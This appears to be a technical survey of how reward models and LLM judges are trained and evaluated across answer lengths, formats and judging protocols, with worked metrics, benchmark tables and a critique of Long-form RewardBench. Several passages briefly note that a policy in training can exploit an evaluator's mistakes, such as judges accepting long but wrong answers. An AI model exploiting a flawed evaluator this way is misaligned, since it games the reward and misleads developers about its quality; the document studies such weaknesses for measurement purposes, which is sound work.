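# How well reward models and judges for language model answers generalise across answer lengths and formats

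## What reward models and judges do, and how answers differ in length and format

Reward models and judges are models that score or compare the answers of language models. Developers use them to train models towards better answers and to measure how good finished models are. An *evaluator* is any such model, or a simple program that does the same job. Developers usually build an evaluator on one kind of answer, such as chat replies of a paragraph or two, and later apply it to other kinds, such as single dates or reports of many pages, where it is often less reliable. Understanding why requires knowing how different evaluators score or compare answers.

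### Scalar reward models, generative judges and verifiers

A *scalar reward model* returns one number for a prompt and an answer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to build one, which is to add a small output layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a score. Its input is a list of numbers of the same size whether the answer has three words or ten thousand. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, call this kind of model a sequence classifier, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists it under discriminative models.

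A *generative judge* writes its verdict as text, often after reasoning. It can be an ordinary chat model given suitable instructions or a model trained for the task. Lambert reprints the judging prompt of MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark. The prompt instructs the judge to compare two answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain the comparison briefly, and finish with a letter for the better answer or for a tie. It also instructs the judge to disregard length, which is hard to reconcile with judging level of detail because a more detailed answer is nearly always longer.

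Judges often work with extra material. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, and a *reference answer* is an answer known to be correct or good, which the judge sees for comparison. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, use both to grade research reports. Their judge writes weighted criteria for each task and scores the report and a reference report on every criterion. The final mark is the report's share of the two totals:

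mark = S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference))

A score of 0.5 therefore means that the report was judged as good as the reference. Du and colleagues added the reference because, in preliminary trials, models tended to give every report a high score when they judged each one on its own.

A *verifier* decides whether an answer matches a reference answer. In the simplest version, a rule extracts the boxed result and returns 1 if it is equivalent to the reference and 0 if not. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for mathematics. For other subjects, it replaces the rule with a small language model, which also deducts half a point when it finds no final answer. Nothing before the final answer affects the score, so a page of muddled working that ends in the right number earns as much as the number alone. The paper's scalar reward model instead scores the whole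 answer without using a reference.

Rules and models also fail differently as verifiers. According to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of verifiers for mathematics, rules often reject correct answers. Model-based verifiers are more accurate on a fixed test set, but a model in training can exploit their mistakes more easily.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Most scalar reward models learn from *preference pairs*. A pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label that marks one as better (*chosen*) and the other as worse (*rejected*). Nobody tells the model what score either answer deserves. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

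P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and the function σ, the sigmoid, turns any difference between scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the model weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

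If the model gives the chosen answer a score of 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The size of the loss's slope determines how strongly training pushes the scores apart. It equals one minus the probability, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order influence its training most.

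Only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability and the same loss, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a reward as the probability that an answer is correct. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every answer to a report-writing prompt, and nothing to answers to quiz questions, would not change the loss. The loss therefore does not guarantee that a 3.0 for a report and a 3.0 for a quiz answer mean the same level of quality.

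A preference label records which answer won but not which quality decided it, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, so the model has to rely on regularities across many similar pairs. If the winning answers happen to share an incidental feature, such as length, favouring that feature lowers the loss just as favouring real quality does.

### Training a model and grading one

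In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the *policy*) writes answers to a set of prompts, and an evaluator gives each answer a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy so that answers with high rewards become more likely.

Training involves too many answers for people to grade. The training runs by Yin and colleagues are small by industry standards, but each goes through about 61,000 answers (60 rounds of 1,024) in roughly three hours.

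In evaluation, the policy is already trained and the evaluator only scores its answers. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which presents a system for writing research reports, uses GPT-5.5 as the judge for one public benchmark and Gemini 2.5 Pro for another. A judge's errors in evaluation cause systems to be ranked wrongly, but the same errors in training do more damage because the policy learns to produce whatever the evaluator wrongly rewards.

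Some evaluators are used both to train models and to test them. SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, uses a prompted language model as its grader. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports using GPT-4o with the SimpleQA grading prompt to assign a reward of 0 or 1 during training, and testing on SimpleQA with the same grader. It also warns that weaker judges may accept excessively long but wrong answers, and so mislead the policy.

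### Changes of length, of format and of protocol

When people find that an evaluator "fails on long answers", they may have changed more than the length. Three things can vary separately, and benchmarks often change several at once.

Researchers measure *length* in tokens, the units into which a language model splits text. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 English words, though the ratio differs between models and languages.

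*Answer format* is the form an answer takes, such as a bare fact, a boxed result, an explained answer, a list or a report. It can change with little change in length. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a strict rule-based verifier rejected an answer that had all ten integers of the solution right but wrote them in two boxes. Developers can prepare an evaluator for such changes. For example, the judge prompt in *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) states that "Yes, because..." counts as correct when the reference answer is just "Yes".

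*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines a *judging protocol* by the number of answers the evaluator is given and the form of its verdict. In *pointwise* judging the evaluator scores one answer, in *pairwise* judging it states a preference between two, and in *listwise* judging it ranks several. In *best-of-n* judging it only picks the best of n answers.

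The same model can judge answers under several protocols. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, uses generative reward models in three ways: it reads off the probability of the word "YES", asks for a score from 1 to 10, or asks for a ranking of four answers. If it finds no score in the output after three attempts, it gives the answer a 5, so a failure to follow the protocol appears in the results as a middling score.

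Scalar reward models are designed to learn from pairs of answers and then score single answers. For generative judges, the compute needed to compare pairs can force the same switch. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training a policy takes roughly six times longer with a pairwise judge than with a pointwise one.

A drop in score that seems to come from longer answers can come from a change in test protocol. Huang and colleagues list a scalar reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, with a score of 95.1 on RewardBench, a standard test with short answers, and 72.7 on their own long-form benchmark. On RewardBench the model has to order a pair of answers, so guessing succeeds half the time. On most of the long-form benchmark it has to rank one good answer above three worse ones, so guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The same model scores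 76.5 on RewardBench 2, a successor whose answers are still short, so most of the drop appears even without long answers.

LongJudgeBench, the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, also mixes the effect of document length with that of task format. Judges assess its research reports one at a time but rank its scientific surveys in groups of four, which at the average survey length comes to about 115,000 tokens per verdict. If a judge does worse on the surveys, the length of each document is only one possible reason.

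### The same question as a fact, a paragraph and a report

A bare answer to the question "When did the Suez Canal open?" is "1869", and an evaluator with the reference answer has little to consider beyond whether that is correct. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, uses a grader that sorts such answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The researchers read 300 graded answers themselves and disagreed with the grader on two.

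A paragraph-long answer might add that the Suez Canal opened on 17 November 1869 after about ten years of digging, and name the man behind the project. The date then has to be right and the explanation has to be clear. The reference answer is also less useful here, because an evaluator that only compares the paragraph with "1869" would miss an error such as naming the wrong man.

A report on the opening would run to several thousand words on the concession, the money, the labour and the effect on shipping. It would still give the date, but as one statement among hundreds. The report could be poor even if every sentence in it were true, because its quality depends mostly on whether it covers the important parts of the subject, follows a sensible order, and is consistent between sections, for example about how long the digging took.

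Published grading schemes follow this shift. Du and colleagues score reports for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, and check the citations separately. They consider it almost impossible to establish a definitive standard answer to a complex research question, so a verifier, which works by matching answers against a reference, cannot grade these reports. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) grades quality, factuality and redundancy, and redundancy hardly applies to a one-word answer. ResearchRubrics, the benchmark that the LongCat developers graded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, has 2,593 expert-written criteria for 101 prompts, or about 26 per prompt.

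The standards for short factual answers and reports can even conflict. The grading prompt of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of SimpleQA, includes an example about the names of Barack Obama's children. The answer "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect, although it contains both right names, because the extra name contradicts the reference. Additional material in a short factual answer mainly adds a risk of error, whereas in a report it earns marks for coverage if it is true and relevant. An evaluator that has learned one of these standards also applies it to the other kind of answer.

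### How long the answers in existing tests are

Most evidence on how reliable evaluators are comes from short answers. Chen and colleagues measured the length of answers in seven widely used tests of judges and reward models, and in the six datasets of LongJudgeBench.

| Test set | What it contains | Mean tokens | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | preferences that depend on context | 94 | 89 |
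| LLMBar | instruction following, with misleading answers | 106 | 49 |
| PreferenceBench | pairs judged by given criteria | 177 | 168 |
| MT-Bench | conversations of several turns | 194 | 142 |
| RewardBench | chosen and rejected answers | 195 | 115 |
| RewardBench 2 | chosen and rejected answers | 312 | 265 |
| JudgeBench | knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code | 446 | 387 |
| LongJudgeBench: long-chain analysis | reasoning that leads to a final answer | 3,053 | 1,693 |
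| LongJudgeBench: creative writing | pairs of literary texts | 3,509 | 2,179 |
| LongJudgeBench: systematic review | clinical reviews and meta-analyses | 4,764 | 4,516 |
| LongJudgeBench: RealDeepResearch | research reports, Chinese and English | 10,131 | 9,610 |
| LongJudgeBench: DeepResearch Bench | research reports, Chinese | 18,013 | 9,605 |
| LongJudgeBench: scientific survey | surveys of a research field | 28,758 | 35,949 |

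By OpenAI's rule of thumb for converting tokens to words, which does not carry over to the Chinese reports, the average RewardBench answer has about 146 words and the average survey over 21,000. Half of the answers in LLMBar have 49 tokens or fewer, which is two or three sentences. The reports in RealDeepResearch are on average 52 times as long as the answers in RewardBench and 23 times as long as those in JudgeBench, which has the longest answers of the older tests. A minority of very long documents raises the mean for the Chinese reports to nearly twice the median. The median report in either collection has a little under 10,000 tokens.

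Long-form RewardBench covers some of the lengths in between. Its chosen answers average 3,208 tokens and its rejected answers 2,741, counted in a slightly different way. The chosen answers in its question-answering part average about 1,460 tokens.

Chen and colleagues argue that the difference is "not merely a matter of output length", because a long document must also be organised, consistent across sections and deep enough on each subtopic. They found current judges unstable across their scenarios. Someone who looks up a judge's RewardBench accuracy before using it on research reports therefore gets a figure measured on answers a fiftieth as long, under a protocol that may not be the intended one, and by a different standard of what makes an answer good. The practical question is when an evaluator trained on one kind of answer can be trusted on another.

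## How to measure an evaluator's reliability across lengths and formats

Developers have to test an evaluator on the kinds of answers it will judge in use. They can divide the test into *cells*, each a combination of answer length, answer format and judging protocol. One cell might contain single dates that the evaluator marks right or wrong, and another might contain research reports of about 7,000 words that it compares in pairs. Developers list the cells that matter in use, collect answers and trustworthy labels for each, and report the results for each cell separately. They then report an average across cells, and should state how much weight each cell has.

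### Choosing the cells and the labels

A judge's results in one cell can be a poor guide to its results in another, even when all the answers are short. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, whose labels record which answer people preferred, and twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct. Only two judges ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks.

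It helps if neighbouring cells differ in only one respect. A developer with a single collection of long answers can sort it by length. Chen and colleagues did this with each of the six datasets in LongJudgeBench, splitting it into four equal bins and computing the accuracy of four strong judges in each bin. Accuracy generally fell with length on scientific surveys, long chains of reasoning and RealDeepResearch reports. It did not fall on creative writing, where some judges did better on the longer texts. The format and protocol stay the same within a dataset, but the longer answers may also come from harder prompts.

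Labels for long answers are expensive. For the medical part of LongJudgeBench, eight graduate students with a background in medicine or biology compared reviews on 30 clinical topics, at a total cost of about 58,000 yuan. Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how well any evaluator can match them. The three experts who scored the reports in DeepResearch Bench agreed 68% of the time. When Chen and colleagues gave eight judges a rubric, each judge's ranking matched the experts' average score on 69% to 72% of the report pairs. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but these judges probably have less room to improve than the roughly 30-point gap to perfect agreement suggests.

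How a developer combines expert opinions can affect measured reliability as much as the evaluator itself does. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. A sensible comparison is the agreement among the experts themselves, calculated with the same statistic. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) calculates agreement for each of the ten pairs of its five annotators, then checks whether the judge's agreement with people falls within the range of those values.

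### Why a pooled average can pick the wrong judge

Suppose that a test set has 900 pairs of short answers and 100 pairs of reports, and that two judges get these results:

| | Short answers (900 pairs) | Reports (100 pairs) | All pairs pooled | Both cells weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 50% | 86.0% | 70% |
| Judge B | 84% | 80% | 83.6% | 82% |

Pooling weights each cell by its share of the test set. Judge A gets 810 short pairs and 50 long ones right, so its pooled score of 860 out of 1,000 beats judge B's 836, even though it does no better than chance on reports. Weighting the cells equally puts judge B ahead. The right weights are the shares of each kind of answer in actual use, so either average can be appropriate. Judge A is the better choice only if reports make up less than a sixth of the work.

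Published averages involve similar choices. *RewardBench* (2024) gives its section of older preference datasets half the weight of its other sections because the labels are noisy and the tasks loosely defined. Readers who want to use a reward model for a different purpose can recalculate the average with other weights, but only if the results for each section are available.

Small cells give imprecise results. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs is

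standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the 100 report pairs, the standard error is 5 percentage points for judge A and 4 for judge B. Two standard errors either side give a range of 40% to 60% for judge A and 72% to 88% for judge B. The test is therefore large enough to tell these two judges apart, but not to tell a judge at 80% from one at 75%. To reduce the standard error to 2 points for a judge near 50%, the developer would need 625 pairs. Showing each pair in both orders does not double the sample, because the two verdicts concern the same answers.

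The medical cell of LongJudgeBench has only 90 distinct pairs, so a result near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Chen and colleagues report 32 results for this cell, from eight judges with and without rubrics and reference answers, and all of them lie between 39% and 60%. With a sample this small, almost any of these judges could be guessing.

### Accuracy when the answers change places

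*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the labels. In pairwise judging, it depends partly on whether the better answer comes first or second, because many judges favour one position. Two common remedies both show the judge every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, but they can give very different numbers. Chen and colleagues average the accuracy over the two orders. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses *consistent accuracy*, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer both times.

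A judge that always picks the first answer is right in exactly one of the two orders for every pair. It therefore gets 50% when averaged over both orders and 0% consistent accuracy. A judge that tosses a coin for each verdict also averages 50%, but gets 25% consistent accuracy, since it is right twice in a row a quarter of the time. If the judge never declares a tie, the two measures have a simple relation:

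consistent accuracy = average accuracy − ½ × (share of pairs where the verdict depends on the order)

If a judge picks the answer in the same position in both orders, it is right once, so the pair adds half a point to average accuracy and nothing to consistent accuracy. Chen and colleagues report the average accuracy and the share of order-dependent verdicts for creative writing. The last column of the table is calculated from these figures using the formula.

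| Judge | Average accuracy | Verdict depends on order | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 27.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the highest average accuracy of the three, but it decides most pairs by the position of the answers. Kimi-K2.6 has a slightly lower average, and nearly all its verdicts depend on the texts. For a developer who will call the judge once per pair in random order, average accuracy predicts how many verdicts will be right. Consistent accuracy better indicates how well the judge distinguishes the answers by their content.

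Repeating the same test does not reveal this problem, because a judge can make the same mistake each time. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when they ran it again, with a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet it also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges, choosing one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

### Agreement beyond chance

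Accuracy includes agreement that would happen by luck. If nine out of ten answers in a cell are correct, a verifier that accepts everything has an accuracy of 90%. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if the evaluator and the human labeller each kept their own label frequencies but assigned labels independently. For the verifier that accepts everything, p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as p_o, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

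When the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, kappa adds little information beyond accuracy, because chance agreement is one half and kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 90%, for example, gives a kappa of 0.8. Kappa is more useful for verdicts such as correct and incorrect, where one label can be much more common than the other.

Some of the gaps that researchers report between accuracy and kappa come partly from how they treat ties. Norman and colleagues found that on MT-Bench every judge's accuracy exceeded its kappa by 34 to 41 points, which they attributed to chance agreement. One judge had 85% accuracy and a kappa of about 0.48. However, their accuracy leaves out all comparisons that people called a tie, while their kappa uses three labels (first answer, second answer, tie). They estimate chance agreement on the three labels at about one third, so a kappa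 of 0.48 corresponds to agreement on roughly 65% of comparisons. About 20 of the 37 points between this judge's accuracy and kappa would therefore come from the treatment of ties, and only about 17 from the correction for chance.

Kappa can also make a good evaluator look poor. Suppose a verifier and a human each mark 95 of 100 answers as correct and agree on 92 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the plain percentage next to chance-corrected measures for this reason. A developer who tests a verifier on short factual answers should do the same, or include enough wrong answers in the test set.

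Kappa can also overrate evaluators that are too lenient. *Judging the Judges* (2024) points out that kappa adjusts for differences in how often the two raters use each label, although the test should detect such differences. The paper discusses *Scott's pi* as an alternative, which has the same formula but calculates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled label frequencies. If 50 of 100 answers are correct, and a verifier accepts those 50 and 40 of the wrong ones, it agrees with the labels on 60 answers. Kappa is then 0.20 and pi is 0.05, and the lower score better reflects how useful such a lenient verifier would be.

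*Rating Roulette* (2025) prefers a third measure, *Krippendorff's alpha*, which also corrects for chance. It handles more than two raters, missing verdicts and different rating scales, so it is convenient when the cells of a test use different protocols.

### Rankings, scores and ties

When an evaluator scores or ranks several answers to one prompt, a rank correlation measures how well its order matches that of the experts. *Spearman's correlation* replaces the scores with ranks and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. *Kendall's correlation* compares the number of answer pairs that the evaluator and the experts put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Both correlations are 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

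If a judge ranks four reports correctly except for swapping the best two, Spearman's correlation is 0.80. Kendall's is 0.67, because five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is not. Spearman's correlation gives more weight to large displacements because it uses the squared differences in rank.

Rank correlations do not measure how strict an evaluator is. A judge that grades every report three points lower than the experts do still has a perfect rank correlation with them. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, therefore also reports the average distance between the judge's grades and the human ones, and kappa for pass/fail decisions. Strictness matters when a developer accepts all answers above a fixed score or compares scores for reports with scores for quiz answers, but not when picking the best answer to one prompt.

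For scores with a few ordered levels, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* uses a *quadratic-weighted kappa*, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so mistaking a 5 for a 4 counts much less than mistaking it for a 1.

Ties need a rule of their own, and benchmarks differ in what they do with them. Chen and colleagues count a tie as correct only when the experts' labels also show a tie. Huang and colleagues count a whole sample as wrong if the best answer shares its score with any of the others. Kendall's correlation in its usual form, called τ_b, is more forgiving:

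τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

C and D are the numbers of pairs that the judge and the experts put in the same order and in opposite orders. T₁ is the number of pairs that only the judge ties, and T₂ is the number that only the experts tie. Suppose a judge identifies the best of four reports and gives the other three equal scores. Three of the six pairs are right and three are tied, so accuracy is 50%, but τ_b is 3/√(6 × 3), or 0.71. Without ties, an accuracy of 50% would mean a correlation of zero.

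This difference can change which judge looks best. In Chen and colleagues' results on the structure of scientific surveys, Qwen3-Max with a reference answer has an accuracy of 82% and a τ_b of 0.64, as expected from a judge that hardly ever ties. Qwen3-32B with a rubric and without its reasoning mode has an accuracy of only 60% but a slightly higher τ_b of 0.67. This combination suggests many tied rankings or failed verdicts, which the benchmark counts as wrong when it computes accuracy. In best-of-n selection, a judge that often ties the leading answers would leave the choice among them to chance.

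Sometimes a tie is the right verdict, for example when a question has several equally good short answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) has a separate subset for this, which checks whether a reward model scores all the correct answers above all the incorrect ones, and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. A model that passes the first check can still lose marks if it strongly prefers one correct answer to another.

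### What guessing would score

Moving from pairs to the best of four halves the result of guessing, from 50% to 25%, and it also lowers the score of an evaluator that is equally good at both tasks. If a judge prefers the good answer to any one bad answer with a probability of 0.9, and the three comparisons are independent, it prefers the good answer to all three with a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

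If a judge's three comparisons between the good answer and the other answers were independent, 90% accuracy on pairs would become about 73% (0.9³) on the best of four, with no change in the answers. In practice the comparisons are not independent, because the same good answer takes part in all of them, and a judge that underrates it is likely to get several comparisons wrong at once. The true best-of-four score is therefore higher than this rule predicts. For pure guessing, the rule gives 12.5%, whereas the real figure is 25%.

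*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) allows a rough check of the rule because it tests the same judges on pairs from RewardBench and on the best of four in RewardBench 2. For a judge with 82.3% on pairs, the rule predicts 55.6% on the best of four, and the judge scored 54.4%. For a judge with 85.5% on pairs, it predicts 62.4%, and the judge scored 62.0%. A weaker judge with 76.9% on pairs scored 54.4%, considerably above the predicted 45.5%. The close matches may be partly luck, because RewardBench 2 also has harder prompts, which would lower scores and offset the gain from overlapping failures.

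### Does Long-form RewardBench show a weakness on long answers?

Huang and colleagues conclude from Long-form RewardBench that reward models do considerably worse on long answers than on ordinary ones. The benchmark's five parts cover questions from Quora, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, creative or professional writing, and mathematical reasoning. The researchers took prompts from existing datasets and kept those that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated above 7 out of 10 for quality. More than 15 models then wrote answers, and the researchers removed any shorter than 200 tokens.

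For the first four parts, language models supplied the labels. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored every answer against them. The researchers picked one answer at random as the chosen answer and added three lower-scoring ones as the rejected answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the chosen answer with each rejected one, and the sample stayed in the benchmark only if the chosen answer clearly won all three comparisons. In mathematics, a rule-based check compared the final result with the known solution.

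The best overall scores are close to 75%. A small scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, leads with 74.9%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 with 74.4%. The paper lists 22 models in all and, for 16 of them, also gives scores on both versions of RewardBench. The averages for these 16 are:

| Benchmark | Answers | Protocol | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | short | better of two | 89.3% |
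| RewardBench 2 | short | mostly best of four | 70.5% |
| Long-form RewardBench | long | best of four, or better of two in mathematics | 69.2% |

Scores fall by 20 points from the first row to the last, and about 19 of them are already lost on RewardBench 2. If the comparisons were independent, a score of 89.3% on pairs would become 71.2% on the best of four, so the protocol alone could account for nearly all of the drop. Seven of the 22 models score higher on the long answers than on RewardBench 2. These averages therefore give little support to the claim of a general weakness on long answers.

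These results do not rule out an effect of length either. Long-form RewardBench may have easier comparisons than RewardBench 2, because it keeps only samples with a clear winner and most of its rejected answers come from smaller models. Easy comparisons could hide a real effect of length. A cleaner test would change only the length and keep the prompts, the kind of error and the protocol the same, as Huang and colleagues do in a separate experiment with inserted errors.

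The 16 models seem to do worse on the mathematics part than their scores suggest, because guessing would get 50% there, compared with 25% on the other parts. They average about 70% on its answers of roughly 6,000 tokens, which seems no lower than their results elsewhere in the benchmark. The same models average 89.3% on RewardBench, which uses the same protocol, so the protocol cannot explain the drop from RewardBench. The length of the answers and the difficulty of the mathematics are both possible causes, and the benchmark does not separate them.

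The ranking also differs from part to part. The leading model scores 87.5% on the Quora questions and a larger model from the same series scores 85.9%, while the other 20 models score between 46% and 61%. Both Skywork models are among the weakest on answers based on retrieved documents, with about 57%. Without the Quora questions, the leader's average would be about 73.5%, and at least seven models would overtake it. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for a developer who wants to judge reports based on sources.

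The sample counts for the five parts add up to about 1,580, but the paper gives a total of 1,816. The total is probably wrong, because weighting Claude Opus 4's five scores by the listed counts gives an average of 74.4%, exactly the published figure. The average length of the chosen answers also fits the listed counts closely.

A more serious objection is that language models labelled about 70% of the samples. Chen and colleagues argue that a benchmark labelled this way is unsuitable for testing language models as judges, because it is circular and may reproduce the preferences of the particular judges that labelled it. GPT-4o, which did the scoring, gained no obvious advantage, since it comes last of the 22 models with 60.9%. It is harder to rule out that the labels reflect preferences that language models share more generally. In the four parts labelled by language models, the chosen answers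 are on average 33% to 56% longer than the rejected ones, compared with only 5% in mathematics, where a rule determined the labels. Huang and colleagues reply that a longer answer often contains more useful information. That is plausible, but only human labels could show how much of the difference in length reflects quality.

### Testing on new questions and on answers from newer models

A test can also overstate an evaluator's reliability because it resembles the training data in ways unrelated to length. Singh and colleagues distinguish two such similarities. The test questions may also appear in the training data, and the test answers may come from the same generation of models as the training answers.

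The researchers took about 40,000 mathematics problems with known solutions and collected 20 answers per problem from each of several models. The older, weaker models solved 17–26% of the problems at the first attempt, and the newer, stronger ones solved 42–50%. Each test pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model, so a judge cannot succeed by recognising the better model's style. The weak and strong test sets contain the same problems. The researchers then trained one set of judges on the weak models' answers and another on the strong models' answers, and tested both sets on both kinds of answers.

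Consistent accuracy for the largest judge, a model with 24 billion parameters trained with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), was as follows on problems it had not seen in training:

| Judge | Answers from weak models | Answers from strong models |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| trained on weak models' answers | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| trained on strong models' answers | 66.3% | 69.7% |

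Reading along the second row, the judge loses 3.2 points when it moves to answers from newer models. Singh and colleagues found a loss of this kind for every judge and every training method in the experiment. But the untrained judge loses 2.8 points as well, so part of the loss exists because the newer answers are harder to judge. Reading down the last column avoids this problem, since the test answers stay the same. Training on up-to-date answers gains 4.4 points there. (The paper's text mentions a gain of 7.6 points for this judge, which does not match its own table of scores.)

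Familiar questions make a larger difference. The judge trained on strong models' answers reached 79.1% on new answers to problems from its training set, 9.4 points more than on unseen problems. Before training, it did about equally well on both sets, so the unseen problems were not simply harder. A developer who tests an evaluator on new answers to training questions would therefore overestimate how well it does on new questions.

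The same design works for length. A developer can train one evaluator on short answers and another on long ones, then test each on both lengths. Comparing the two evaluators on the same long answers shows the effect of training on long answers. Comparing one evaluator's scores on short and long answers would also reflect any difference in difficulty between them. Huang and colleagues varied the length of the training answers in a similar way, but tested on a single benchmark of long answers.

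### When the mix of tasks is uncertain

Even with good measurements for every cell, a developer may not know how often each kind of answer will occur. The developer can then calculate the average accuracy for each plausible mix. In the earlier example, if reports could make up between 10% and 40% of answers, judge A's accuracy would be 86% at the low end and 74% at the high end, while judge B's would be 83.6% and 82.4%.

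*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) offers a more formal guarantee, which applies to individual verdicts. It builds on *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. If there are two possible labels, such as correct and incorrect, a set with one label is a definite verdict and a set with both is an abstention. The method uses a sample of labelled cases to choose the sets so that they contain the true label with a given probability, such as 90%.

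This guarantee fails if the mix of tasks changes. The usual correction gives more weight to the labelled cases from groups that have become more common. If the labelled sample was 10% reports and the new work is 50% reports, each report counts five times as much. In practice the developer has to estimate both shares from limited samples. CS-WCP calculates a range for each share, considers every combination of weights within those ranges, and keeps any label that at least one combination would keep. The probability that the set contains the true label is then at least

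1 − α − δ − τ − κ

where α is the error rate that the developer accepts (10% in the experiments) and δ is the probability that one of the estimated ranges is wrong. The last two terms measure changes that the method does not correct. τ covers changes in the cases within a group, for example if the new reports are longer than the old ones. κ (which has nothing to do with Cohen's kappa) covers changes in how likely a label is for the same kind of case. Unlabelled data cannot put an upper limit on either.

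Shihab and Afrin tested CS-WCP on 336 transfers from one task to another. Coverage fell below 90% in 128 of them with ordinary conformal prediction and in 48 with CS-WCP. But CS-WCP's sets contained an average of 1.87 of the two possible labels, so it abstained most of the time. A procedure that ignored the evaluator, and returned both labels nine times out of ten and none otherwise, would reach 90% coverage with an average of 1.8 labels. A simpler method, which treats the estimated shares as exact but uses a stricter error rate, fell below 90% in slightly fewer transfers than CS-WCP (38), with an average of 1.89 labels.

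The method also requires the labelled sample to include every group that occurs in the new work. Changing the weights can correct for a larger share of reports in the new work, but only if the sample contains some reports.

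## Why evaluators miss errors in long answers

An evaluator can miss an error in a long answer for several reasons. The error may be too small a part of the text to affect the verdict, or it may be in a part that the evaluator gives little weight. The evaluator may not know the fact that the answer gets wrong. It may give a high score to an answer with little substance because the writing is fluent and the coverage broad. Experts may also judge long answers by criteria that the evaluator does not apply. Developers need to know the cause because the remedies differ. A reference answer can supply missing knowledge and a rubric can name the criteria, but neither makes a judge notice a single bad sentence deep in a long answer.

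### One error among thousands of words

If a judge graded answers by the share of statements that are true, one false statement would lower the score of a ten-statement answer to 90%, but that of a 500-statement report only to 99.8%. If the judge had to round its scores to a whole number from 1 to 10, the report would get the same mark as one with no errors.

Huang and colleagues tested this dilution by inserting errors into answers of different lengths. They took 100 prompts from Long-form RewardBench, leaving out mathematics because an inserted error would break the chain of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 answered each prompt at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers then made two versions of each answer, one with a false statement or a harmful phrase and the other with a similar but true or harmless statement in the same place. An evaluator was correct if it preferred the second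 version. They tested GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model from the Skywork series on 7,200 such pairs.

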